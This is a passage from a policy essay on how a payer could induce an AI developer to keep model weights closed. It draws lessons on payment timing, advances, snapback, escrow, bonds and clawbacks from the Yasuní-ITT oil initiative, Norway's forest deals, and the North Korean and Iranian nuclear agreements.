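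The value of an advance depends on how much it changes the developer's beliefs. In the example of a year's delay, a trusted payer could promise $855 million at the end of the year. If the developer saw an even chance that the payer would refuse to pay, the payer would have to promise $1,710 million. If an advance of $100 million persuaded the developer that the chance of payment was 80 percent, the year-end promise could fall to $1,069 million. A payer that intended to pay would save $541 million after accounting for the advance.

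The advance has to come on top of a sufficient later payment. If a trusted payer moved $200 million of the $855 million to the day of signing, the developer would already have that money the next day and would publish, because publishing would be worth $1 billion and waiting $819 million.

Early payments can still be conditional. In Punjab, inspectors could check for burning only after the harvest, and recovering an advance from a poor farmer would have been difficult. But anyone can check every day whether a developer has published its model weights, so the payer could make its first payment after one week without a release. In the example, that payment would be about $28 million, which would give the developer early evidence that the payer keeps its word.

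Weekly payments would leave the developer with little to lose if its gain from releasing the weights suddenly jumped. As the developer came to trust the payer, the two could move to monthly and then quarterly payments, which would give the developer more to lose by releasing. Jack and colleagues similarly expect farmers to need advances less as they come to trust a programme. But trust takes time to build, and a new model is most valuable to release in its first weeks, when the developer would have the least to lose.

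## Payments to leave forests and oil fields untouched

Governments and charities have also tried to pay owners to leave much larger assets untouched, including a national forest and an oil field worth billions. Here too, the owner can start destroying the asset at any time, and the loss is permanent or lasts for generations. None of the deals was a controlled trial, but they show how payers and owners behave when the sums are large enough to affect a national budget.

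### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador offered at the UN General Assembly to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in return for at least $3.6 billion from the rest of the world, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*. That was about half of what the government expected to earn by drilling, and Ecuador said it would forgo the other half. The plan became known as the Yasuní-ITT initiative, after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields. The park is in the Amazon and is among the most biodiverse places on Earth. Two Indigenous peoples, the Tagaeri and the Taromenane, live there in voluntary isolation.

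The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) opened a trust fund for the money in August 2010. According to *Management and Taxation in Environmental Projects* (Villca Pozo and San Lucas Ceballos, 2015), contributions were meant to pay for renewable energy projects, which would pay the fund a yearly fee, and the fees would support reforestation, research and social programmes. Ecuador's government had three of the six votes on the steering committee, and its chair had the casting vote. Contributors were therefore giving Ecuador money to spend, and needed a safeguard in case it later drilled.

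That assurance was the Yasuní Guarantee Certificate, which the government issued for the amount of each contribution of $50,000 or more. UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund* sets out the terms. The certificate earned no interest and did not mature as long as Ecuador left the oil in the ground. If the government decided to start prospecting, it would have to refund the face value to the holder, and any uncommitted capital in the fund would go towards these refunds.

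Even a full refund would have been too small to deter drilling by itself. If contributors had paid the whole $3.6 billion and Ecuador had then drilled, it would have earned about $7.2 billion from the oil, by its own estimate, and owed the certificate holders $3.6 billion, leaving it $3.6 billion ahead. It would also have had interest-free use of the contributors' money in the meantime.

The refund also depended on Ecuador's creditworthiness. Dirk Niebel, then Germany's development minister, questioned whether Ecuadorian state debt was adequate security and cited Argentina's record as a warning, El Comercio reported. Ecuador had itself defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008.

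### Why the money did not come, and what happened to it

By 2013, other countries and private donors had pledged $336 million and delivered $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of the target (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016, *Sell the oil deposits!*). Ecuador's campaign team had spent $7.3 million on fundraising. That August, President Rafael Correa cancelled the initiative. He said the plan was "ahead of the times" and that the international community could not or would not understand it (Ecuador Times, *Government cancels the Yasuní-ITT initiative*).

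Most of the delivered money was in UNDP's fund. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*, its financial statement to the end of 2014, accounts for it as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions, including $0.64m from Ecuador itself | $10.58m |
| Interest earned | $0.04m |
| Transferred to projects | $0 |
| Fees and running costs | $0.67m |
| Refunded to contributors | $8.62m |
| Balance left | $1.33m |

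UNDP returned about four fifths of the money to contributors within a year and a half of the cancellation. It still had the money because the fund had never financed a project. The certificates played little part in the refund. If the money had gone into dams and wind farms, certificate holders would have had to collect from Ecuador's treasury, and Bucaram and colleagues found that the legal and financial arrangements for doing so were unclear. The episode is therefore some evidence that a trustee can return unspent money, but almost none about whether a state will repay what it has spent.

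The initiative failed much earlier, because hardly anyone paid. The weak refund was probably one reason, since Niebel raised it, but contributors had others. Niebel also worried about the precedent, because about 30 similar reserves around the world contained raw materials. Correa could stay in office only until 2017, and nobody knew whether the next president would keep the promise. Bucaram and colleagues add that buyers elsewhere could replace Ecuador's oil with other oil. They estimated that if this cancelled half the benefit, the loss and uncertainty about the size of the benefit would together have kept the certificates at least 60 percent cheaper than ordinary carbon credits, even over a long horizon.

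Some of the researchers they cite think the idea was sound and blame poor execution instead. Harstad would also predict this result for a buyer who is content as long as the owner waits. The result doesn't prove his theory, though, because a payer with any of the doubts above would have behaved the same way.

No country had signed a contract to pay the $3.6 billion, so none was in breach. But the payers fell short first, and Ecuador then did what it had said it would do. The price also did not adjust for changes in the oil's value. Spread over ten years, $3.6 billion is $360 million a year. Petroecuador, the state oil company, later estimated that closing the fields would lose $800 million to $1.2 billion a year in revenue, according to BNamericas' *Ecuador’s president could postpone decision to close ITT oil block*.

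### A ban that pays the owner nothing

Petroecuador began pumping in 2016. Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023) reports that by August 2023 the fields had 230 wells, produced about 57,000 barrels a day and had brought in more than $4.2 billion. That is more than Ecuador had asked the world to pay, although it is revenue, not profit.

On August 20, 2023, Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop the drilling, with no foreign compensation. The Constitutional Court had already ruled that the government would have one year to wind down the operation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered the state to close the block by March 2026.

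Mining Weekly's *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve* reported that the government closed its first well in August 2024, the month of the domestic deadline, and announced a plan lasting about five and a half years. Petroecuador said it had closed 10 wells by the end of that year and would close 48 more in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025). In a May 2026 interview for Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026), Juan Bay, the president of the Waorani people, said that still only 10 of the 247 wells had been closed.

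Production has barely fallen since. The block averaged 43,000 barrels a day in the first four months of 2026, 3.6 percent less than a year earlier (Richani, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, 2026). The government has now asked the Constitutional Court to extend the deadline for the shutdown to 2034, ten years after the original one (Amnesty International, *Ecuador*, 2026). In September the Waorani marched to protest the delay (Amazon Watch, *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*).

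Faced with a wave of gang violence, President Daniel Noboa proposed a moratorium on the closure so that the state could keep the income. Closing the wells would also cost about $654 million. A referendum and two courts have achieved less than their supporters hoped because the government that has to carry out the ban is also the owner that loses money from it. A payer that relied on Beijing to forbid the release of weights would likewise have to worry that Beijing might not enforce the ban if it became expensive.

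### Norway pays by results

Norway has paid to keep forests standing on a much larger scale, mostly after the forest had been preserved. In November 2009 it promised Guyana up to $250 million for the years to 2015. Guyana has one of the world's lowest deforestation rates, so paying only for improvement would have earned it almost nothing. The two governments instead agreed on a reference deforestation rate of 0.275 percent a year, about halfway between Guyana's own past rate and the average for developing countries.

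For each hectare by which Guyana's losses fell short of that rate, the formula credited it with 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide at $5 a tonne, or about $1,835. Most of this money rewarded Guyana for forest it would probably have kept anyway. A second rule gave Guyana a reason to limit clearing. If deforestation went above 0.056 percent, Norway would reduce the payment in steps, and at 0.1 percent it would pay nothing.

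The formula tracked deforestation closely but did not account for what Guyanese could earn by clearing forest. Gold mining caused most of the deforestation, and the gold price reached a record in 2011 while the carbon price stayed at $5. Deforestation rose to about 0.08 percent in 2012, above the first threshold but still very low.

*Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions in a high forest cover, low deforestation country* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) estimates that Guyana lost 35 percent less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the agreement, based on a weighted mix of similar countries. Losses rose again after the payment period. With only one treated country, the figure depends a good deal on the choice of comparison, but the pattern matches what happened in Uganda when the payments to forest owners stopped.

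Guyana complained that the money was slow to arrive. Norway paid into a fund with the World Bank as trustee, and the fund released money only for projects that had passed its partners' checks, so Guyana could meet its commitments long before it had anything to spend. Guyana stayed in the agreement anyway and later found another buyer. In 2022 Hess, an American oil company with a share of Guyana's offshore fields, agreed to buy at least $750 million of forest carbon credits, at an average price about four times what Norway had paid.

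Norway offered Indonesia up to $1 billion in May 2010, most of it for verified cuts in emissions from deforestation. A year later, Indonesia suspended new licences to clear primary forest and peatland. After nearly a decade of preparation, the two governments agreed on a first results payment of $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of avoided emissions, or $5 a tonne. The money had not arrived by September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement, citing the non-payment. Norway said the two sides had still been discussing how to transfer it. They signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

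In *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective yet contribute little to Paris pledges*, Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) compared land covered by the suspension of licences with similar land outside it. They found that the policy kept at most 0.65 percent more dryland forest standing. Because Indonesia is so large, that still avoided 68 to 87 million tonnes of emissions by 2018, worth $339 million to $434 million at Norway's price. By this measure, Indonesia had earned far more than it had received.

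Indonesia made the suspension permanent in 2019, before it had received a results payment, and kept it after ending the agreement. Norway's money can't have been the main reason, since palm oil exports bring Indonesia more than $20 billion a year. The government also wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2015 forest fires, which had covered much of the region in smoke. A payer should welcome an owner that has its own reasons for restraint, but should also ask how much its money adds.

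### The dolphin hunters of Fanalei

The Solomon Islands villagers in Harstad's example had fewer such reasons. Harstad took the story of the unpaid villagers and the 900 bottlenose dolphins from a single newspaper report. *Resumption of traditional drive hunting of dolphins in the Solomon Islands in 2013*, by the biologists Oremus, Leqata and Baker (2015), checked what had happened.

Researchers visited the village of Fanalei in March 2013 and examined its hunting records. Fanalei had stopped hunting in 2010 in return for money from a foreign charity and had resumed early in 2013. By the time of the visit, the hunters had killed at least 1,500 pantropical spotted dolphins, 159 spinner dolphins and 15 bottlenose dolphins. The main point of Harstad's account is therefore correct, but the toll was higher and very few of the animals were bottlenose dolphins.

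It is less clear who defaulted. Villagers' representatives told reporters in January 2013 that they had received only about 700,000 of the promised 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. The charity, the Earth Island Institute, blamed a group in the capital for misusing money meant for the village. If that is right, the charity paid but the hunters didn't get the money, and they had no reason to care whether the charity or the group had failed them. A payer that sent money to a government in return for a company's restraint could have the same problem if little of it reached the company.

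The hunters' incentive to hunt had also grown. Islanders use dolphin teeth as jewellery and in bride price, and Oremus and colleagues found that the price of a tooth rose about fivefold between 2004 and 2013. Even if paid in full, a sum fixed in 2010 might not have kept the hunters from hunting for much longer.

### When American farmers' contracts expire

The United States is a more dependable payer. Under the Conservation Reserve Program, which began in 1985, the Department of Agriculture pays farmers a yearly rent to keep environmentally sensitive land under grass or trees, usually for 10 to 15 years. Few farmers plough early, because they would generally have to repay all the rent received so far, with interest. The rent reflects what local cropland would earn when the contract begins, and it doesn't increase if crop prices later rise.

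Many contracts expired when crop prices were high. Maize prices more than doubled between the mid-2000s and 2012, and farmers with expiring contracts could either sign a new one, if the government offered it, or go back to growing crops. *Grasslands, wetlands, and agriculture* (Morefield, LeDuc and colleagues, 2016) mapped what happened to land with expiring contracts in 12 Midwestern states between 2010 and 2013. About 30 percent of it went back to growing one of five major crops.

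Neither side had defaulted. The farmers had done what they were paid to do and were free to stop. Most of the land stayed out of those crops, partly because many owners signed new contracts and partly because returning some land to crops costs more than it earns. The fields that were ploughed again had held their soil and sheltered wildlife for a decade or more. The government could rent them again later, although the habitat would need years to recover.

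### Gradual loss and a single upload

After almost any failure of a deal to protect a forest or an oil field, some of the forest or oil remains for a payer to protect. If Guyana had cleared forest at 0.1 percent a year, the rate at which Norway would have stopped paying, it would still have had 99 percent of its forest ten years later. Petroecuador has pumped about 50,000 barrels a day since 2016. That is roughly 180 million barrels in ten years, or about a fifth of the oil that Ecuador had offered to leave in the ground, and a payer could still make an offer for the rest.

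Norway could reduce its payment in proportion to the damage and keep paying to protect the remaining forest. A payer for closed weights couldn't do this, because the first upload gives everyone the whole model and a promise not to upload it again is worthless. The payer would also have to avoid delays like Norway's. Indonesia's forests were still there when the $56 million arrived, but a developer could have lost patience and published its weights while the two sides were discussing the bank transfer.

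Slow destruction also limits what an owner can gain at once. Guyana's miners could clear only so much land in a year, so Norway could keep most of the forest standing with modest annual payments worth far less than all the gold beneath it. A developer that releases model weights can collect the full gain in an afternoon, so its remaining payments must be worth more than that gain.

Slow extraction puts the owner at a disadvantage because payers see no reason to hurry. After the cancellation in 2013, Ecuador took about three years to produce the first oil, in 2016. The contributors could have made a better offer in that time, but they collected their refunds instead. A payer would have more reason to act quickly if a developer had a finished model and planned to release it the following week.

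## Payments to states to stop short of a nuclear weapon

A state that knows how to make bomb material can act much faster than a logger or an oil company. Other governments have offered several such states fuel, trade and money to stop short of building a nuclear weapon. Two of the resulting agreements, with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, specified what each side owed and when. Both agreements broke down, and the order of the payments contributed substantially to their failure.

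### North Korea's oil and reactors

In 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction, all well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The country had also just unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It would freeze these facilities in return for oil and two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bombs. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply them.

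Summaries by NTI, a non-proliferation organisation, and by KEDO itself list what each side owed. The main obligations fell due in this order:

| When | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month | Freeze the reactors and the plant for extracting plutonium, with inspectors watching | |
| By October 1995 | Maintain the freeze | Deliver 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
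| Each year until the first new reactor was finished | Maintain the freeze | Deliver 500,000 tons of oil |
| After a significant part of the reactor project, but before key nuclear components arrived | Let inspectors account for all its past nuclear material | Deliver the components afterwards |
| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Finish two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each |

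The oil was a flow payment, which the *Agreed Framework* describes as an offset for the energy that North Korea gave up through the freeze. The reactors were a deferred and much larger payment. KEDO expected them to cost about $4.6 billion, while the United States spent roughly $400 million in all, mostly on oil.

The rule about inspections let North Korea keep its past plutonium production secret until KEDO had spent a lot of money on construction, and it let KEDO withhold the parts the reactors needed to work until the inspectors were satisfied.

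North Korea had reason to doubt that the reactors would arrive. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to get them financed and built, and added a fallback in case the project failed through no fault of North Korea's. But the fallback needed Congress's approval, and Clinton's party lost control of both houses less than three weeks later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, Congress was critical to whether the administration could carry out the deal.

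Oil deliveries often ran late, partly because Congress was reluctant to fund them. The reactors fell much further behind, and KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* puts the earliest realistic date for the first reactor at 2008, five years late. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a five-year delay removes 38 percent of a payment's present value. KEDO's members hadn't cut the reward on paper, but North Korea could reasonably have felt that they had cut it by more than a third. (The reactors were probably worth less to North Korea than they cost, because its power grid was too weak to carry their output.)

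In October 2002, American officials said that North Korean diplomats had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. KEDO suspended oil shipments the next month. On December 12, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced on January 10, 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

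### Who broke the Agreed Framework

One reading is that North Korea cheated. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities, but North Korea had also promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea about two dozen centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

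The other reading is that the United States didn't deliver what it had promised. The reactors were years late, Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000, and the two countries never opened the diplomatic offices they had planned.

Both accounts are right about the facts, but neither explains everything. North Korea seems to have begun buying enrichment equipment in the late 1990s, well before the reactors' target date, so it can't simply have been retaliating for a missed deadline. But it could already see by then that the project was in trouble, and a state that doubts it will be paid might well start a second programme as insurance.

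The plutonium freeze is easier to judge. It held for eight years while the oil was being delivered and ended within weeks of the oil stopping, much as one would expect with a flow payment. It also had a lasting benefit, because the two unfinished reactors decayed so badly that North Korea never completed them. North Korea held back at the sites inspectors were watching but opened another route to a weapon elsewhere. A developer paid to withhold one named model could similarly train another that the contract did not mention.

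North Korea also found that breaking the agreement did not end the offers. In February 2007, four months after North Korea's first nuclear test, the United States and four other countries promised it energy aid worth a million tons of heavy fuel oil, or two years' supply under the old agreement, for shutting down and disabling Yongbyon. A recipient that expects a second offer like this has less reason to keep its first promise. In the condition for restraint, the B term measures this effect.

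### Iran's limits and the sanctions relief

The 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The European Union also took part. Iran had to act first:

| When | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2016 | Remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and disable a reactor | |
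| January 16, 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps | Stay within limits on enrichment and stockpiles | Lift or suspend most nuclear-related sanctions and free funds frozen abroad |
| October 2023 | Seek ratification of a stricter inspection agreement | End further sanctions |
| October 2025 | | End the UN resolution behind the deal |
| January 2026 to January 2031 | Be released from the main limits in stages | |

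The 2015 nuclear deal was mainly meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal and about a year afterwards.

Iran gave up uranium and equipment, but American sanctions relief came in short instalments. Congress had written many of the sanctions into law, so the president could only suspend them, with waivers that lasted 120 or 180 days. On May 8, 2018, four days before a renewal was due, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its main limits.

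Iran kept to those limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to maintain trade. In May 2019 Iran gave them 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. It then abandoned its commitments in five steps, beginning with the cap on its stockpile and ending in January 2020 with the last limits on its centrifuges. The steps were about 60 days apart, which left time to bargain. In September 2019 France proposed a $15 billion credit line if Iran returned to compliance, but the United States did not agree to it.

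Iran later enriched uranium to 20 percent and, from April 2021, to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. By mid-2025, US intelligence estimated the breakout time at probably less than a week.

### What snapback could take away

The payers could also bring back the old UN sanctions through a procedure diplomats called snapback. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return.

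Snapback would have ended Iran's future benefits without recovering any past ones. Iran would have kept the money it had earned from oil since 2016, and the agreement said that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. In the condition for restraint, snapback reduced V, the value of what Iran still stood to receive, but added little to P, the penalty for breaking the deal.

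The same snapback clause would do very little in a contract over weights. If the developer that receives quarterly payments for a year's delay published the weights just after the second payment, it would already have received $543 million. The clause would cancel the remaining $272 million, but any payer would stop those payments after a release anyway.

Snapback was useful in Iran's case because the payers were a group of governments that disagreed. Without it, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions and let Iran keep the benefits after a breach. A fund for AI restraint with several member governments might need a similar rule, under which payments stop after a release unless the members vote to continue them.

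Using snapback also risked ending the whole deal, because Iran had said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Britain, France and Germany held back for years, even after Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. This risk would matter less for weights, since publishing a full model would clearly be a major breach. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly every other member of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal.

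The three European countries triggered snapback, which restores UN sanctions, on August 28, 2025. They offered to delay it for six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response didn't satisfy them, and the sanctions returned a month later. The three countries' right to use snapback would have expired on October 18, so as payers they had a reason to act before then, just as a developer has a reason to publish before an announced ban takes effect.

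By then, the threat of snapback had lost most of its force because Iran had little left to lose. The United States, which had provided the most sanctions relief, had reimposed its sanctions in 2018, and China, the main buyer of Iran's oil, rejected the UN measures as invalid.

### Who goes first in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that tied the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz to waivers for Iranian oil exports. It also set a 60-day deadline for an agreement on the nuclear programme and the remaining sanctions. The deadline passed on August 17 without an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

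The memorandum relied on steps that either side could reverse. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that, according to US officials who read the draft to journalists, it would waive sanctions without permanently ending them and would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Dilution leaves the uranium in Iran but lengthens the time Iran would need to make a bomb. In November a senior Iranian official repeated that Iran would not send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

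The order of steps is now one of the main obstacles to a US-Iran deal. In *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, Higashi (2026) writes that Washington wants everything settled in "one big shot", including the removal of the uranium, while Tehran wants to proceed in phases. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) describes an American demand for nuclear concessions up front. In Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026), an Iranian official said that Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar in November but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands.

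Iran's position is understandable because it went first in 2015 and lost most of the benefits within three years. The American position is understandable too, because the United States no longer knows exactly what it would be paying for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it has not seen this stock since the bombing in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and its European allies complained to the IAEA's board in November that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" for a year and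 a half.

Staged exchange is difficult when the payer can't check what the other side has at the start. Inspectors could at least search for 440 kilograms of uranium and weigh it, but nobody can count the copies of a model's weights. The payer would instead have to pay for the weights not being released.

### Whether inducements work

The best-known cases are unrepresentative of nuclear bargaining. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) describes many states that used nuclear technology to win concessions. In the 1960s, Japan used the prospect of building nuclear weapons to help get Okinawa back from the United States, and in 2003 Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in return for sanctions relief.

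Volpe argues that a state seeking concessions for stopping short of a bomb has to look able to build one, but the closer it gets, the harder it is to convince anyone that it will stop once it receives them. It can reassure the other side by accepting limits on its breakout capacity or bringing in a mediator, but it has to give up more to do so with each technical advance. A state therefore bargains best when it has only just learned to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A state with an advanced programme can still reach a deal, as Iran did, if it gives up a lot up front for modest rewards.

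By this reasoning, a developer with a finished model would struggle to reassure a payer. Unlike Iran, it can't lengthen its breakout time by dismantling equipment, because its hosted service needs the weights. Bas and Coe's theory leaves somewhat more room for late deals, since it allows for a second window when a programme seems close to success. Neither theory was designed for an action that takes hours, such as releasing weights.

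Volpe also advises Washington to keep providing the promised benefits as long as an agreement lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to renege. This advice fits both North Korea and Iran, but the evidence for the theory is thin because it comes mainly from three detailed cases. Volpe also looked for episodes where states had clearly decided to bargain with their technology. The pattern could be quite different among states that never tried to bargain or that nobody offered to pay.

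It is also hard to show statistically whether these payments work. Only a few dozen states have ever built the facilities to make bomb material, and governments don't offer inducements at random. They tend to make large offers to the states that worry them most, which are also the most likely to build a bomb. Comparing states that received offers with states that didn't could therefore make payment look useless or even harmful. If payers instead chose states that were already losing interest, payment would look more effective than it is.

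In a 2014 study, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that since the late 1970s sanctions had rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. A count of imposed sanctions misses those successes. Successful inducements could be just as hard to see, as when an ally never starts a programme because it already receives military protection.

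*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) offers a theoretical reason why payments might be rare. In its model, one government can attack another or pay it to disarm under inspection, but can't see whether the other has built weapons or how much it wants them. If the second government were sure of being paid, it would save the cost of building weapons and collect the money anyway. But the first government wouldn't pay if it knew there were no weapons. Payments therefore occur only when the second government builds unpredictably and the first is unsure whether it has weapons.

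This argument applies poorly to a model the public already uses. A developer can't collect money for withholding the weights of a model it never trained, because its customers would notice that the model didn't exist. It also trains models to sell access to them, whether or not anyone will pay it to withhold the weights. The argument applies better to a system a company or government says it has built in secret.

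### Months of warning and hours of warning

Both nuclear agreements relied on the time between a decision to break them and the finished result:

| Decision | Time to the result |
|---|---|
| North Korea restarts its plutonium facilities, December 2002 | Nearly four years to its first nuclear test |
| Iran breaks out while observing the 2015 limits | About a year to the uranium for one bomb |
| Iran breaks out in mid-2025 | Perhaps a week to the uranium, and months more to a weapon |
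| A developer publishes a finished model | Hours |

Snapback, the agreement's process for restoring sanctions, shows most clearly how the deal depended on a long breakout time. It allowed about 35 days for resolving a dispute before a party went to the Security Council, and sanctions took another 30 days to return. This was fast enough when Iran's breakout time was a year, but too slow to stop Iran once it was a week. By 2025 Israel and the United States had turned to bombing. If a developer or state released model weights, even a response on the same day would probably come too late.

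The value of inspections also depended on warning time. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong that the degree of access would be crucial to any new deal with Iran. Monthly inspections are valuable when a state needs several months to turn what inspectors might find into a bomb. Monthly visits to Moonshot would have added little, because a release of model weights is public anyway.

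The threat of force in nuclear bargaining also depends on advance warning. An attack before a state finishes its bomb can keep it from getting one, at least for a while. Someone paying a developer not to release model weights would have almost no time to act between the developer's decision and the release.

Iran's five steps also show how much an option that keeps its value helps when the payer defaults. Iran could break one limit, wait for a better offer and then break another, losing little by waiting because its ability to enrich uranium did not go out of date. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a party that waits 60 days loses about 1.6 percent of the value of such an option. A developer whose gain from release halves every six months loses about 22 percent over the same period, or $217 million on a gain of $1 billion. It would have a strong reason to publish the weights at once when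 a payment failed to arrive.

Even with no warning time, a payer could still pay in arrears, but KEDO's record would not encourage a developer to wait years for a reward.

A payer could also try to create warning time by contract, for example by requiring the developer to announce any release 60 days in advance. The payer could then raise its offer if the release gain had jumped. This would provide some of the protection of a large year-end payment without leaving the payer owing $855 million. Even if the talks failed, hospitals and power companies would have had 60 days to repair their systems. An announced date might also hurry a payer that was waiting in the hope of paying nothing.

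Developers sometimes give notice anyway, as Moonshot did with K3's weights. But a promise of 60 days' notice is also a promise to withhold the weights for those 60 days, and the developer in the example would gain $217 million by breaking it. A company would need some other reason to comply, such as a penalty of at least that size or a government that enforced the delay.

China's government is the obvious candidate for such payments because it already has a registration rule for AI exports. The rule gives very little warning, since DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered within six days. Beijing could add a waiting period without banning open releases, and a payer might find a waiting period easier to buy than a permanent promise not to publish. It would not stop an engineer from copying the weights and posting them anonymously.

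## Escrow, bonds and clawbacks

A developer that agrees to wait a year for $855 million risks not being paid, while a payer that pays on signing risks the developer keeping the money and publishing the weights anyway. Escrow protects the developer by having the payer give the money to a third party, who passes it on once the developer has met stated conditions. Bonds and clawbacks protect the payer. A bond is money the developer deposits in advance and loses if it releases the weights. A clawback is the payer's right to recover money it has already paid.

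Escrow, bonds and clawbacks let the payer and the developer agree on a payment date that one of them would otherwise be foolish to accept. The payer must still offer at least as much as the developer gives up by waiting.

### Adding a bond and a clawback to the restraint condition

Let K be the bond, M(t) the money the payer has paid by time t, and ρ the share of it that the payer can expect to recover after a release. The developer then holds back if

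V(t) ≥ G(t) + B(t) − P(t) − K − ρM(t).

P now covers only other penalties, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. A bond of $300 million lowers the required value of continued restraint by $300 million. If the payer has already paid $400 million and expects to recover a quarter of it, the clawback lowers the requirement by another $100 million. Escrow has no separate term because it affects V, since a developer counts a future payment at full value only if it is sure the money will arrive.

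A single payment on signing gives a developer no reason to keep withholding the weights unless the payer can claw it back. Suppose the developer of the model with a $1 billion release gain has posted no bond and is due no further payments. If recovery is certain and complete, a lump sum of $1 billion is enough. If the expected recovery is 50 percent, the lump sum must be $2 billion, because the developer would expect to keep half of it after publishing.

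ρ combines several uncertainties. Suppose the payer has a 70 percent chance of proving a breach, 60 percent of the money is still recoverable, and collecting it takes three years without interest. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ρ is about 0.31, and the lump sum has to be $3.2 billion. A payer with weak legal rights is better off paying in stages than paying a larger sum up front.

The amount at risk can fall as the model ages. The payer needs to be able to recover $1 billion on the first day, $500 million after six months and $250 million after a year, so a contract could reduce the clawback on that schedule. The developer could then spend the money without fear of a claim years later.

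Few start-ups could deposit a bond of that size from their own funds, but the payer can supply the money. Suppose it pays $813 million on signing for a year's delay, and the developer immediately deposits the full amount as a bond that earns 5 percent interest. At the end of the year the developer collects about $855 million if it has kept the weights closed, and nothing if it hasn't. It would have received the same if the payer had put $813 million in escrow. The two arrangements differ in who legally owns the deposit, which matters if one side goes bankrupt or a creditor tries to seize the money.

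Once the money is in escrow, the payer can't save money by defaulting when the model has become less dangerous. The developer can also drop the surcharge it would have demanded for the risk of default, which was $114 million in the earlier example. Both benefits depend on the third party paying.

### Iran's money in London and in Doha

The United States and Iran have used third-party accounts twice, with opposite results. In January 1981, under the Algiers Accords, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The Bank of England released the money once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. As the two governments had agreed, most of the money went to repay or secure Iran's bank loans, and Iran received less than $3 billion.

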